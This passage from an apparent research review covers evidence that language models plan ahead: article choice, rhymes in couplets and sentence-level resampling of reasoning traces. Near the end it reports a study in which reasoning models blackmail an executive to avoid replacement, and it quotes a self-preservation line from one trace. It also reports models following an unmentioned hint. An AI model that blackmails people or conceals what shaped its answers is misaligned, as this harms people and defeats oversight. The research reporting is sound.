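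These interventions measured the probability of the article, so they tested backward planning. The evidence for forward planning comes from a separate experiment, in which Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the same features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The features apparently affect the article only where the sentence already needs one.

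### Could there be a simpler explanation?

The "accountant" feature could favor "an" directly if the direction it adds to the residual stream resembled the output vector for "an" and some other mechanism raised both articles. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again while freezing all other features, leaving only direct effects on the output. Zeroing them then did less harm, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

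Alternatively, the model may have stored "an accountant" as a single unit. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* provides evidence against this from three other models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. It identifies a direction in the models' token vectors that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. The direction came from words whose spelling matches their sound, yet it correctly classified at least 95% of the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

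The study then created 500 artificial tokens, put each one in a Chinese sentence, and had the models translate the sentence into English. Moving a token along the sound direction, without changing anything else about it, shifted the models' preference from "a" to "an". The models could not have memorized an article for a word that had never appeared in their training. The experiment shows that the word's sound controls the article, but it doesn't show that the models chose the word in advance, because the word was already in the prompt.

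### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Hanna and Ameisen answered the single-unit objection with a different task, in which a number determines the verb before it, because a phrase such as "is 1" is unlikely to be stored as one word.

| Task | Prompt | Expected continuation | Recall of the less common form | Effect of changing planning features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | "an": zero up to 1.7B, above 0.8 at 14B | Large for "an" |
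| is/are | At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there | is 1 | "is": poor below 8B, perfect from 8B | Large for "is" |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo (the octopus) | "la": never above 0.6 | Little |

The small models could do the subtraction but got the verb wrong, writing sentences like "there are 1 dog". As with the articles, freezing the other features weakened the effect of the interventions.

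But a model could choose the verb without the exact number. It could compute that the answer is singular, write "is", and determine the number separately. The is/are results make the single-unit explanation less likely, but they don't rule this one out.

In Spanish, the article depends on the noun's gender. Recall of "la" improved with model size but stayed mediocre, and the interventions did little because few planning features were active. Some of those features represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is less capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

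They had more success with Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In a test of only ten sentences, they replaced the features for one noun with those for another and checked whether the measure word changed to match. It did in 20% of cases for the weakest model and 52.2% for the strongest. With other features frozen, the effect was still about half as large, possibly because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

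### Steering the answer to a question

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method that needs no transcoder. This let them test 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". For each pair, they made a steering vector from 13 questions that suggest each noun, and added it at a single position near the end of a new question, before the model began its answer. The last word of the question usually worked best, but sometimes the question mark did.

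In all 23 models, steering toward "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering toward "eye" did the reverse. The nouns changed less reliably. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other produced that other noun only a fraction as often as questions written to elicit it did. Maar and colleagues think the planned answer is spread over several positions, so changing one position replaces only part of the answer.

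The two nouns in every pair take different articles, so the steering vector may contain information about the article itself. Adding the vector could then turn "an" into "a" without changing the planned noun. The shift in articles is therefore weaker evidence of backward planning than the result of Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with frozen features.

A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B comes closer to separating the two explanations. It used questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", followed by "Now there". On this question, steering at the question mark toward an answer of 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have influenced the number in some way other than through the verb.

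That question was unusually easy to steer. Across all test questions with an answer of 3, steering toward 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. When the answer was 1, steering toward 3 produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never "3", as one would expect if the model can determine the verb and the number separately.

Steering changed the article in models as small as 1B, although Qwen-3 1.7B never chose "an" in the other test. In the steering experiments, Maar and colleagues selected questions that small models could answer and included examples with both articles in their prompts. They also measured any shift in how often each article appeared, which is easier to achieve than making "an" the top prediction. The model size at which this ability appears therefore depends heavily on the test.

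### Planning and improvisation in code

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in ordinary programming problems that were not designed to require it. They applied the criteria described in the previous section to 60 problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solves. They call it improvisation when a feature promotes a later word but affects the output only immediately before that word.

Of the 60 problems tested, the method found planning in 13 and only improvisation in 11, and left 36 unclassified. Some of these were ambiguous because the later word already appeared in the prompt, or because suppressing the features turned the output into nonsense, in one case a page of quotation marks. The 13 problems are 54% of those classified but only 22% of those tested, and neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model plans.

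One of the clearer cases resembles the choice between "a" and "an". When asked for code that forms the largest possible number from a list of digits, the model begins with "digits.sort()". A feature promoting "sort" is active just before the model writes "digits". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model began with "max_num = 0" instead, never sorted the list, and failed the tests. The model could still have sorted the digits on a later line, so the disappearance of "sort" is more informative than the disappearance of "1" in the earlier example, where the closed bracket left no place for "1".

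Nainani and colleagues also ran the base model, before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In some of its failures, the base model was planning for the wrong word. On the digits problem, it planned for "max" instead of sorting. On another problem it had two competing plans, and suppressing the wrong one made it produce the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves plans that the base model can already make. But there were few problems, and the planning ones may just have been harder.

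### Does one word ahead count as planning?

The a/an results meet both conditions of the strict definition. A representation of the noun is active before the article, and changing that representation changes the article. The frozen-feature test makes it unlikely that a direct link to "an" explains most of the effect. English speakers also need some idea of the noun before saying "an", and Maar and colleagues cite research that calls this kind of preparation planning.

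The case against calling this "planning" is that representing "accountant" at "is" immediately helps the model predict the next token, "an". Ordinary training rewards this directly, and so would the myopic training described in the previous section, so the model doesn't need to prepare anything for later positions. It also has only two articles to choose from, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it compares different ways of reaching a goal.

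Reading research uses the same a/an contrast to study prediction. If people expect "a kite" after "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", their brain responses might change as soon as they read "an". *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* did not reproduce this effect with 334 people, although *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* (2026) points to differences in method that may limit that result. Sion cites a psychological classification that treats prediction and planning as separate abilities, and the a/an results are consistent with either.

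"Planning" is a fair description if it means only that the model anticipates a noun and adapts the word before it. The results are little evidence of longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for different tasks, and they suggest that models learn each one only when it sufficiently reduces the training loss. Training may also do little to encourage planning further ahead, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have chosen "a". The same Qwen-3 models showed little backward planning when they wrote couplets, in which the planned word comes at the end of a whole line.

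## Interventions on a planned rhyme

A couplet tests planning over a longer distance than "an accountant" does, because the second line has several words before the one that must rhyme with the end of the first. If the first line ends in "fright", a model using late lookup could write "and hoped that dawn would end the" with no rhyme prepared, then attend back to "fright" and write "night". Alternatively, the model could represent "night" early and write a line that leads to it, which would be both forward and backward planning.

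A finished couplet does not show whether the model planned the rhyme in advance or chose it only at the end of the second line. Several studies have therefore altered the model's internal states at the last word of the first line, at the newline token that follows, or at both. The second line has to match the sound of that last word. The newline has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from earlier positions through attention.

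### "Rabbit" at the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph for "rabbit", much of the influence ran through the newline. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the second line began. Those features then strengthened others, at the end of the second line, that promote the word "rabbit". The researchers had expected late lookup, with features for the rhyme and the topic combining at the last moment.

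To find out where these features matter, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. Since "green" does not rhyme with "grab it", this shows that the newline can determine a particular word as well as a sound. The last word of the first line may still be important, because the test used features for whole words and not the features for the sound of "it".

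The evidence for backward planning comes from the words between the newline and the planned rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the newline promote features for comparisons, which lead to phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines without the comparison, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that the model relies on the plan than adding "green", because it removes features the model had activated by itself.

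They also added the "green" or "rabbit" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "meadow" and "verdant" both lead up to the ending. In a poem about a bot, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where no earlier word in the line leads up to "green". One of the published "rabbit" lines ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

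Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan.

### Steering one token in 23 models

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behavior in 23 open models and also steered those models' answers to questions. They used ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light", and had another model write 105 first lines for each. For each family, they used 85 lines to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To steer from one family to another, they added the vector at a single token, with a strength of 1.5. For every pair of families, they sampled 50 second lines for each of the 20 test lines.

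Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, usually in the lower layers. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Even in those two models, specific words were harder to control than rhyme families. After a line ending in "tight", steering toward "light" or "night" changed that word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models, which would fit the results for Haiku.

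To test for backward planning, they introduced a regeneration metric:

1. Have the model write a second line. After a first line ending in "brick", it might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. Delete the first line and the last word, which leaves "And stood for years, enduring every".
3. Have the model complete this fragment, and count how often the new word rhymes with "brick".

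The fragment contains no sign that it comes from a poem. If the model still tends to end it with a word like "trick", the earlier words must favor that ending. Maar and colleagues estimated the chance level by measuring how often the new words fell into the other rhyme families, and all 23 models scored above it.

By the same metric, lines that the models wrote under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to theirs, so steering had changed the words before the rhyme to suit it. For example, without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

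Much of this effect in Gemma 2 9B passes through two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. Maar and colleagues steered at the newline, saved the two heads' outputs at the position where the steered and unsteered lines diverge, and inserted only those outputs into an unsteered run. In the "brick" couplet, the lines diverge between "every trick" and "sun and rain". Inserting the outputs raised the logit of the steered continuation minus that of the original from −2.6 to 4.61. Full steering raised it to 5.48, so the two heads recovered 89% of the effect. In three other couplets they recovered between 59% and 93%.

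Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they contribute much to the next token only at certain positions, usually toward the end of the line. This looks partly like late lookup, but "sun" comes two words before "rain", so the heads can also influence words that lead up to the rhyme.

### Qwen-3 attends back near the end of the line

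Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in the same Qwen-3 models they used in their tests of articles, with 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model's couplets rhymed exactly about 60% of the time and shared at least the rhyming vowel about 80% of the time.

In the larger models, attribution graphs suggested the following sequence. The model shows little sign of planning when it begins the second line. A few tokens before the line ends, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active. They cause attention heads to attend back to the end of the first line, which other features mark. The heads copy features for the rhyme sound into the second line, where they promote a rhyming word.

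Interventions supported this account. When the researchers amplified fivefold the features that signal an approaching line end, near the start of the second line, the models rhymed more than two tokens early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets the models had previously rhymed, suppressing the same features cut the rhyming rate below 20% in all but the smallest model. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect. The lines remained fluent in both cases.

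To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added the features of another rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed more than they would from random sampling alone.

But those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original second line and the steered one, then had the model finish both with steering still on. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines. With steering off, it finished the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They concluded that Qwen-3 plans forward but shows little backward planning in couplets.

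The results for the 8B and 14B models leaned slightly toward backward planning. In a minority of graphs for the 14B model, a feature for the rhyme word was active shortly before that word. For example, a "night" feature was active before "in the night". To study such features outside poetry, the researchers strengthened them while the models continued children's stories. About 10% of the 14B model's outputs were coherent and contained both the feature's word and a phrase that prepared for it. So the model may sometimes plan a short phrase even if it does not plan the whole line.

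### Readable in several models, effective in one

Ma and Rui compared what probes can read from the model's state at the newline with what changes when that state is replaced. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that ends the second line, and tested them on another 200. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the probe at the newline clearly outperformed one at the first token of the second line. This advantage was not distinguishable from zero in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. In Gemma 3, the advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

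Similar probes trained on ordinary text served as a control. Their accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes at the newline in couplets did far better, even though the rhyme came eight tokens later on average. This kind of readout is therefore not available at every position in every text.

However, in a couplet, unlike in ordinary text, the first line already narrows down the last word of the second. Even if the newline's state held only a copy of "fright", a probe could learn that "night" and "light" are likely endings. The same objection applied to counting sequences. A stricter control would predict the ending from "fright" alone and check whether adding the newline's state improves the prediction.

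Patching gave a very different picture from the probes. In each of Ma and Rui's five pairs of prompts, the first lines ended in words with similar meanings and different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". The following are the shares of continuations that took the other prompt's rhyme when they patched all layers at once:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
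| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only one of 14 models in which patching the newline had a substantial effect. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), with rates for individual pairs ranging from 40% to 90%. This test used only five pairs, but a repeat with steering vectors and many more prompts produced rates of 85% to 95% at the newline in layers 30 to 40. Steering at the newline still had no effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models.

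Around layer 30 of Gemma 3 27B, interventions at the newline began to work just as interventions at the last word stopped working. This is likely because attention copies the rhyme information from the last word to the newline around that layer, so an intervention at the last word affects the copy only if it is made in an earlier layer.

To find the heads that make the copy, Ma and Rui ranked heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention from the newline to the last word. The top head put 99% of its attention on that word. Patching the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect. Path patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole state. Adding more heads lowered the rate, to 32% with fifteen. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

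The newline in Gemma 3 27B thus has an effect, but Ma and Rui note that its state might matter only when someone artificially replaces it. Maar and colleagues instead prevented the same model's second line from attending to the first line's last word, to the newline, or to both. The model rhymed poorly when they blocked both. When they blocked only one, it still rhymed well, though its lines led to the rhyme somewhat less often than with no blocking. The model therefore seems to use both positions, and either can largely replace the other.

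### Smaller models and a newer Claude

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the Haiku steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Attribution graphs were not available for the transcoders used, so Jacopin chose features by the words they promote. In one test, the prompt ended at a newline and the model had to write the whole next line. Steering Gemma 2 2B toward "around" made that word come first in 703 of 720 lines but did not change the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the poem's original ending.

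This result shows that a feature promoting a word may promote it only as the next token, wherever the feature is active, without making the model plan to use the word later. If the feature search found only features of this kind, it could have missed a plan.

Jacopin therefore ran a second test without features, on Gemma 2 2B. It used pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word before the newline, and replaced the newline's state in every layer with the state from the other poem. The rhyme switched to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. The newline states of the paired poems did differ, so the newline contained information about the preceding word that the model did not use for the rhyme.

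Nainani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the instruction-tuned version of that model. Given the "grab it" line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" affected the output only at the final position. No group of features met their criteria for planning.

Jacopin suggests that the difference from Haiku may be due to model size. Ma and Rui's results partly fit this, since the newline mattered only in the largest Gemma 3 model. But the newline had no effect in a Llama model more than twice as large, so size cannot be the whole explanation, and architecture or training presumably matters too.

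Results for a more capable Claude model are intermediate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). For Claude Opus 4.6 on the same carrot couplet, the description of the state at the newline suggested a plan to end with "rabbit".

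The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed a state from each version and added the difference at the newline only. The intervention worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other lines were odd, and one ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". As with "green" in Haiku, the new endings do not rhyme with "grab it", so the state at the newline influences more than sound.

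Replacing the newline's whole state with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but consistently changed it to "mouse" in Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may be spread over several tokens, or may matter most at a layer they did not alter. The reconstruction may also have been imperfect.

### Separating late lookup from planning

Altering the last word of the first line cannot distinguish planning from late lookup, because both depend on that word as the cue for the rhyme. Suppose a model writes "and hoped that someone would" and only then attends back to find the sound it must match. If a researcher has replaced "fright" with "fear" in the model's internal state, the model will find the sound of "fear" and write "appear", even though it planned nothing. Late lookup would therefore be enough to explain why steering the last word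 changed the rhyme in all 23 models, and why it did so 40% of the time in Qwen-3.

The newline is a better place to intervene, since it is not the cue. But it can hold a copy of the cue, and in Gemma 3 27B the five heads appear to write one there. At the end of the second line, a model could attend to that copy just as it could attend to the cue itself. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, and their prompts supplied the first three words of the second line. Their experiment therefore locates the information that determines the rhyme, but does not test whether the rest of the line leads up to it.

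Adding "green" to Haiku's state provides stronger evidence, because looking up words that sound like "grab it" would not produce "green". It shows that an early state can specify the ending, which is forward planning. Even so, a model could store "green" and use it only at the end of the line, as the line about the helpful bot suggests.

An intervention on a planned rhyme shows backward planning only if the words leading up to the rhyme change to suit the new ending. Hanna and Ameisen found that these words changed, but not in ways that favored the new rhyme. In Haiku, by contrast, the comparison disappeared along with "rabbit", and "verdant" appeared before "green". These Haiku examples are the most direct evidence of a planned rhyme, but they come from one model and a few published lines.

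Lookup and planning can also occur in the same line. A model might attend back to "fright" three words before the end, select "night", and then write "in the night", in which case it would have planned the final phrase but not the whole line. The Qwen-3 features for an approaching line end and the two heads in Gemma 2 9B both seem to act at about this point.

### A disagreement about backward planning

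Maar and colleagues found that steered lines lead to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines lead to theirs. Hanna and Ameisen found that steered lines do not favor the new rhyme at all. Both teams tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of model family cannot be the whole explanation. Their methods differed in several other ways:

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families | Five Qwen-3 models |
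| Intervention | Average difference between whole states | Selected features for rhyme sounds |
| Second lines | 50 random samples per prompt | The most likely line |
| First line, when the model fills in the last word | Deleted | Kept |
| Steering at that point | Absent | On in the main test, off in another |

The last two rows may explain most of the disagreement. When the first line is deleted, the model sees only the second line, so even a modest hint in its wording can affect the result. When the first line is present and steering is on, the model already has strong evidence about the rhyme. Suppose that "bathed in a golden" alone raises the probability of "light" from 1% to 30%. If steering already determines the rhyme in most couplets and fails in the others whatever the wording, that hint will hardly change the total. Turning steering off does not solve this, because the first line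 then favors the original rhyme.

The interventions may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen say their rule for selecting features missed many of the relevant ones. Part of the original plan could have remained and continued to influence the line, even when the line ended with the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues shifted the whole state, which probably changed the plan more completely.

But shifting the whole state can also change the topic. First lines that end in words like "light" and "night" may be about the sky more often than other lines. A steering vector made from them could lead the model to write about stars, and a line about stars tends to end in "night" whether or not the model planned a rhyme. The chance level in the regeneration metric does not correct for this effect, because it is based on other rhyme families, whose words suit other topics.

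Differences in the size of such steering vectors also complicate comparisons between models. Jacopin found sizes ranging from 4.0 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier of 1.5 may disturb one model much more than another. This is a bigger problem for ranking models by how much they plan than for judging whether a given model's steered lines favor the new rhyme.

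To settle the disagreement, one could apply both interventions to the same Qwen-3 models and first lines, then score every steered line with both tests. If Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines still favor the new rhyme after the first line and the steering are removed, their test missed backward planning. If only the lines from Maar and colleagues' method do so, the disagreement comes from the intervention. Vectors computed from matched lines, like those ending in "fright" and "fear", would change the sound but barely change the topic.

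The regeneration metric could also measure how far ahead the model plans. One could delete the last two, three or four words instead of only the last, and let the model finish the line. If the steered lines favored the new rhyme with one word missing but not with three, the model would have prepared only the final phrase, as late lookup followed by "in the night" would predict. If they still favored it with half the line missing, the model would have been writing toward the rhyme from much earlier.

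## Evidence from regenerating parts of a reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so thousands of tokens can separate an early idea from the answer, compared with the few words before a planned rhyme in a couplet. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studied traces that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

Earlier sentences in a reasoning trace exert much of their influence on the answer by changing what the model writes next. Suppose a model writes that it will convert a number to decimal, does the conversion, and reads the answer off the result. The first sentence may have determined the answer, but by the end the model may need only the converted number. Attention weights, gradients and attribution graphs are computed on a fixed text, so they would mostly attribute the answer to the number.

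Bogdan and colleagues regenerate the text one sentence at a time, because a token is often only part of a reasoning step, while a paragraph can contain several.

### Replacing one sentence

To measure the importance of a sentence S, they cut the trace just before it and have the model write 100 continuations, each of which begins with some new sentence T. They also cut the trace just after S and generate another 100. Then they compare the final answers:

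importance(S) = D[p(answer | S replaced by T, T unlike S) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)], summed over the possible answers a

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and increases as they become more different. This score, called counterfactual importance, includes effects through both the internal and the written route. It measures the size of the effect but not whether the sentence helped.

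The condition "T unlike S" matters because the model often replaces S with a paraphrase. Suppose 80% of continuations are right when S stays. When the model replaces S, half of the new sentences repeat its meaning and also lead to 80% right answers, while the other half lead to 30%. Without the filter, the replacements average 55% right answers, and the score is 0.16. With the filter, they average 30%, and the score is 0.58. Bogdan and colleagues converted sentences to vectors with a separate model and kept a replacement only if its cosine similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median in their data. If fewer than about ten replacements pass the filter, the score becomes unreliable.

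### Plans and second thoughts

The experiments applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model trained on traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten competition mathematics problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time. GPT-4o labeled the role of every sentence. Sentences that state a plan, express doubt or revisit an earlier step had the highest counterfactual importance. Sentences that calculate or recall facts had lower importance, although they made up more than half of all sentences. The pattern was similar in R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems.

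One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, but the right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three bits. The share of continuations that reach 19 falls over sentences 6 to 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes to convert the number to decimal. One replacement for that sentence, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", also led to the right answer. The filter should remove replacements like this one, because it means nearly the same thing as the original.

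The choice of problems limits how far these results extend. If every continuation reaches the same answer, no sentence can score highly. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that when reasoning models decide whether to refuse a request, independent continuations from the first 20% of a trace generally reach the same decision, and most later segments do not change it.

### Forcing an early answer

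An older approach that takes less compute is to interrupt the trace after each sentence and make the model answer at once, for instance by adding "Therefore, the final answer is". This tests what the model can already answer at that point, whereas resampling estimates where the text is likely to lead. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations mattered most by the forced-answer measure. The measure did not detect the importance of sentence 13, which proposes a conversion, because the model had to answer before it could carry the conversion out.

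In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced early answers from three newer models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B. They excluded traces in which the reasoning added little. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, Gemma reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

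To test whether the remaining text mattered, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces and forced a new answer. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. But when they changed numbers before the jump, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had no intact later text that might have corrected the error. When they changed half of the numbers after the jump, 28% of the answers changed, so the model still reads the later text even though that text adds little when left unchanged.

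### Three measures on the same traces

Resampling one trace of average length takes roughly 30 million tokens. Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two measures that need only the finished text.

One method uses attention. For every head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences, and then averaged the attention that each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. In some heads, a few sentences receive far more attention than the rest. Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads and select them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tended to attend to the same sentences (a mean correlation of 0.60), but randomly chosen heads also did so to some extent (0.45). Removing the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, out of the model's 1,920, cut its accuracy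 from 64% to 28%. Removing 512 mostly different heads from the same layers cut it to 37%.

Receiver heads attend most to sentences that plan, express doubt or check earlier work. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the same selection method on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and also found that many of the selected sentences involved planning or self-reflection.

The other measure extends attention knockout to whole sentences. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to a sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the predicted probabilities of those tokens changed. This prevents the sentence's activations from affecting later tokens, but the text itself stays the same, so a later sentence that repeats the blocked content still makes it available.

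| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Attention suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Attention suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver-head attention and attention suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

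The agreement with resampling is weak, but it is unlikely to be chance, since the correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces for receiver heads and in 19 for suppression. A rank correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, and 0.34 means about 12%. A researcher who used receiver heads to pick the ten most important sentences would probably miss many that resampling would pick. The two methods disagree, for example, on sentences that check earlier work, which receiver heads attend to strongly but which have low counterfactual importance.

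Some of the disagreement is noise. With 100 continuations, a probability near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and many effects of one sentence on another are not much larger than that. The measures also capture different effects. Once the model has carried out a plan, hiding the plan may change little, even if the model would have written something else without it. Hiding a calculated number may disrupt everything that uses it, even when resampling shows that the model would have calculated it anyway. For these reasons, Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial. The correlations suggest that the measures are related, but they are too low for one measure to validate another.

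Bogdan and colleagues add several cautions. A later sentence may be overdetermined, meaning that more than one earlier sentence could have produced it on its own. Removing any one of them then has little effect, as in the capped toy model. A sentence's position also affects its receiver-head score. Attention to late sentences is split with more text, which lowers their scores, but they are closer to the sentences that attend to them, which raises their scores. Finally, suppression gives the model an input unlike any it receives in normal use.

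Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete a sentence from the finished trace instead of blocking attention to it, then use one forward pass to measure the change in the log-probability of every later sentence. Their method did better than the suppression method in 19 of the 20 combinations of four reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, and five sets of problems. But the test favors their method, because it scores both methods by deleting sentences and measuring the drop in log-probability.

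### Content that comes back

Removing a sentence does not help much if the model makes the same point three sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore check the rest of each new trace. If the content reappears, they cut the trace there and resample again. The number of cuts needed before the content stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate importance only from traces in which no later sentence resembles the one removed:

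importance++(S) = D[p(answer | no sentence from S onward is like S) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

They used this on a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The ordinary importance score was about the same for all kinds of sentence, but with the new score, sentences that form a plan stood out. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after being cut one to four times and had almost no effect (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003).

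The high score for plans is partly built into the method, because a trace that never mentions a threat is unlikely to end in one. The low score for self-preservation is more informative. It suggests that writing self-preservation sentences does not drive the blackmail. However, the model still reads in the prompt that the assistant will be replaced, and this could influence it without appearing in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues also do not treat the result as settling whether self-preservation plays a role.

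The researchers also tested the common practice of inserting handwritten sentences into a trace. Sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt, had almost no effect when the researchers wrote them or took them from another trace. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself generated them at that point, and in some cases they eliminated the blackmail. A handwritten edit that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that a step is unimportant.

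### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Regeneration can also isolate the influence a hint has through the written text of the trace. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored one of the wrong answers. They found 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of the trace, and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on.

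Including more of the trace made the model give the hinted answer more often, usually with a gradual rise. The hint had therefore shaped many sentences slightly, and no single sentence was responsible for the answer. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often.

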